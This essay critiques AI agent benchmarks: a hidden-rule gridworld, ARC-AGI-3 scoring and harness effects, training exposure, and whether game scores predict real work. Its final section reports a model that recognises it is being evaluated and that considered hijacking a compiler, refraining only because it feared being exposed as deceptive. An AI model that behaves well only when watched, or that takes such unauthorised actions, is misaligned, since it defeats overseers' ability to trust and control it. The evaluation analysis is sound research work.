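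Some squares follow an undisclosed rule. If the agent interacts with one when the agent's energy is high, the square has a 50 per cent chance of producing a key fragment. If the agent's energy is low and a hazard is next to the square, the square becomes a hazard. The agent can also spend energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares.

The researchers tested five models in 50 random games at each grid size:

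| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 clearly did worse as the grid grew, but many of the other differences are too small to interpret. When each success rate comes from 50 games, the difference between two rates near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so the changes in which model came first may be due to chance.

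The study also gives no score for an ideal player, so it is hard to judge how badly the models did. The maps guarantee only two key fragments and two rule squares. If a map had no others, and each rule square worked once, a perfect player with plenty of energy would get the third fragment in 75 per cent of games. Hidden squares and extra rule squares can raise that limit, and noise and failed moves can lower it. A program with access to the full map and the rules could estimate how many games were winnable.

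Qwen3 spent much of its energy in the early steps interacting with squares and rarely looked around first. But every model had to reply with a single action and no explanation, and Qwen3 ran in its non-thinking mode, so it could not reason in writing as the models using a thinking mode could. Its near-zero score may reflect this restriction more than an inability to adapt.

GPT-5 mini won in the fewest steps on average, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take as a sign that it partly inferred an unstated goal of being efficient. However, each model's average includes only the games it won, so a model that wins mainly easy games will appear efficient. The system prompt also told the models that actions have costs. A fairer comparison would use only maps that all the models solved.

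The timing of the changes creates a similar problem. On the two smaller grids, the four stronger models' winning games averaged between 23 and 55 steps. Most of these games must have ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100, and many before its first jump at step 50. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how well the agent explores under noise and much less on how well it recovers from a change in itself.

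To separate the difficulties, the researchers switched off all but one and varied its strength. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when jumps came every 10 steps, and moderate noise appeared to help some models. The researchers suggest that disruption can force useful exploration. This is possible, but they tested each setting in only five games. An agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent will win at least four out of five, or at most one, 38 per cent of the time, so peaks and dips like these are likely even if the setting has no effect.

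The prompt also included a warning that the world could change, and some of the changes appeared in the event log. These cues made the test easier than detecting a silent change, as does the light that signals a change in a simpler grid. Running the same maps without the warning or the log entries would show how much the models depended on them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, hides the rules and the goal as well. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for a competition.

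The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline. If people typically need $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent needs $a_l$, the level's score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, so the agent scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the weights as triangular. With these weights, the first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the total, so an agent that matches people on that level and finishes no others scores about 5 per cent. An agent can therefore score very low even if it has worked out some of the rules.

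When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's April rescoring. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch score as 0.51 per cent and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score in July, 7.78 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for a newer model on the semi-private games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

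The difference lies in the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. It passes on the observations, carries out the actions and determines which parts of the past remain available to the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features. For Astra, it also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations.

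| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns. Even without extra reasoning, Astra did better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The amount of reasoning also made much less difference with the adapter. A likely explanation is that Astra could build on its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again at every turn. In the Standard harness, though, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, so some of the variation has a cause other than the amount of reasoning.

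This resembles the control for memory in which researchers wipe an agent's memory and measure how far its performance falls. OpenAI had found the same effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. (OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48 per cent. People can solve every game, but a player who needs twice the baseline number of actions earns only a quarter of the credit.)

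Both harnesses test a model together with some form of memory. The Standard harness measures how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down, while the adapter measures how well it plays with its developer's memory system. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings of its products, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use one. ARC Prize wants a common interface for comparing models from different companies. But a common interface may still favor some models, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and another company's model may depend less on that reasoning.

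Comparisons across harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

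### Planning inside a home-made model

Harness designers can also help a model in other ways. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves memory, tools and planning open, and that a harness can run code to carry out a strategy the model has discovered. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, then uses it to plan. Zeng and colleagues report scores of 98.98 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any model's weights.

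ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, and the method of combining runs biases them upward. If a game scored below 80 on the first run, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Suppose each run of a game had an even chance of scoring 100 or 0. The average run would score 50, but the better of two runs would average 75. The size of this bias is unclear, though it couldn't account for most of the rise from Sol's 13 per cent in the Standard harness.

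ARC Prize saw Astra write similar programs in another harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools. The score also counts only actions in the game, not moves that an agent tries out in its own program. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This shows that it needed little experience of the game, but solving the games was expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

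ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models. It now finds that once a frontier model has understood a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It also points out that every game has fixed rules, no randomness and a definite goal. Astra's score therefore doesn't show how it would handle rules that change after it has learned them, as in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid.

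### Prior exposure and the problem of reading grids

A language model may have read about the games during training, or its developers could have adjusted a harness until it worked on the public ones. Such exposure can raise scores considerably. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, from the software company Agno, reports that a small Gemini Flash model scored 37 per cent on the public games when it started from nothing. With notes that GPT-5.6 had made while playing, it scored 96 per cent and used a third as many output tokens per game. Agno presents this as a useful way to share knowledge between models, and it may be. But the second score is a poor measure of the Flash model's ability to work out the games for itself, because GPT-5.6 had already made the discoveries recorded in the notes. Solutions in a model's training data could have the same effect without being visible in the prompt.

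Hidden games reduce this risk but can't remove it entirely, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the games to those servers. In LatentGym, researchers can draw new target numbers for every run, so a model can't have memorised them. But the models' training data certainly included descriptions of binary search, which is an excellent strategy for a single game. That may partly explain why the models kept using it after the evidence favoured a better strategy.

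Presenting images as text may also cause errors. In both the lava grid and ARC-AGI-3, the models received a picture as rows of symbols, and GPT-5-mini walked into lava after miscounting columns. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that difficulty perceiving grids of numbers limits ARC-AGI-3 scores more than difficulty planning does.

*DiG-bench* (2026) recreates five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of characters instead of grids, while following the original logic as closely as possible. People were more efficient than AI in the original games, but *DiG-bench* did not find this advantage in the string versions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from human vision. The comparison is inconclusive because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships and have no exact equivalent in a string.

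In OpenAI's experiment, Sol received the same text grids in both versions of the test, so easier observations can't explain why its score nearly tripled. Perception may still have been part of the problem. When Sol could access its earlier reasoning, it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game before each action, so it could use one correct reading of the grid for many moves.

### Do game scores predict useful work?

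These tests matter beyond games if they help predict how well an agent will handle longer, messier tasks. Mittal and colleagues hope to extend LatentGym to customer support and other work with tools, but their published tests use only games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka cite failures in real deployments as a reason for building their grid, but they don't compare the models' scores with results from such deployments.

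A low game score can be a poor forecast of how a model will perform on other tasks. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and completed Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI. The harness explains part of this contrast. A prediction based on the Standard harness would have applied to a setup that few customers use.

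High scores on general tests can mislead too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Argon 53 points on a broad index of model ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra and one more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Android Bench has 30 long programming tasks, such as moving an app to a new architecture. Argon succeeded at 21.3 per cent of them, GPT-6.1 Sol at 29.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 40 per cent, according to Pplware's *Próprio teste da Google arrasou o novo Gemini 4 Argon no Android*. Argon finished 81.8 per cent of the tasks but often failed the final check. Each model used a different company's coding agent, so these results again compare whole systems, and 30 tasks are too few to conclude much from the eight-point difference between Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol.

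Even a strong correlation between games and work would need careful interpretation. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two tests may produce similar rankings. What we want to know is whether the game score helps predict success at work once we already know a model's general ability. If $r_{gw}$ is the correlation between games and work, and $r_{gc}$ and $r_{wc}$ are their correlations with general capability, the correlation that remains is

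$$r_{gw \cdot c} = \frac{r_{gw} - r_{gc}\,r_{wc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gc}^2)(1-r_{wc}^2)}}$$

Suppose that game scores correlate at 0.8 with success at work and 0.9 with general capability, and that success at work correlates at 0.85 with general capability. After controlling for general capability, the correlation between game scores and success at work is only 0.15. A customer who already had a measure of general capability would learn very little more about success at work from the game scores.

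A good study would choose models with similar general scores, such as Argon and Astra, and give them the same games and the same software, web and business tasks. Each model would keep the same harness, and the tasks would include recurring facts that nobody points out. If models that exploit the repeated targets in number guessing also learn a customer's unstated preferences, the toy test measures something useful. A web task that the model can finish in one attempt wouldn't test this, even if it looked realistic.

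Researchers could also test for a causal connection by training models on games and measuring the effect on their performance at work tasks. LatentGym's results are modestly encouraging, since training on three games raised the total reward on a fourth by 2 to 21 per cent. But the fourth was also a short text game with the same ten-game format. To learn whether the skill carries over to work, researchers would need to train one model on several tasks and another for an equal amount on a single task, then test both on, say, a sequence of related software faults.

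### When a model recognises the test

A small grid is obviously artificial, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka even tell the model in the prompt that it is playing in a gridworld. If a model tries harder because it knows it is being tested, the result is still evidence of its ability, but perhaps not of how it usually behaves.

Recognizing a familiar type of puzzle can also lower a model's score. Puzzles in books are usually independent of one another, so a model that takes number guessing for a textbook exercise may not look for a pattern across ten games, though it might readily look for one across ten requests from the same customer. Researchers could test this by presenting the same hidden pattern as a game and as office work, with equally difficult decisions, and checking whether the model adapts sooner in one of them.

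The problem is more serious in safety tests, where a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog commentary on Google's safety report, thezvi reports that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessor, with mixed evidence about how much this affects its behaviour. In one example, Argon considered hijacking a compiler, but decided against it after reasoning that this would make it famous in a research paper as a deceptive AI. That reason might not apply if Argon believed that nobody was studying it. An agent in the off-switch grid could avoid the switch or leave it alone for the same kind of reason, and its path through the grid would not show this.
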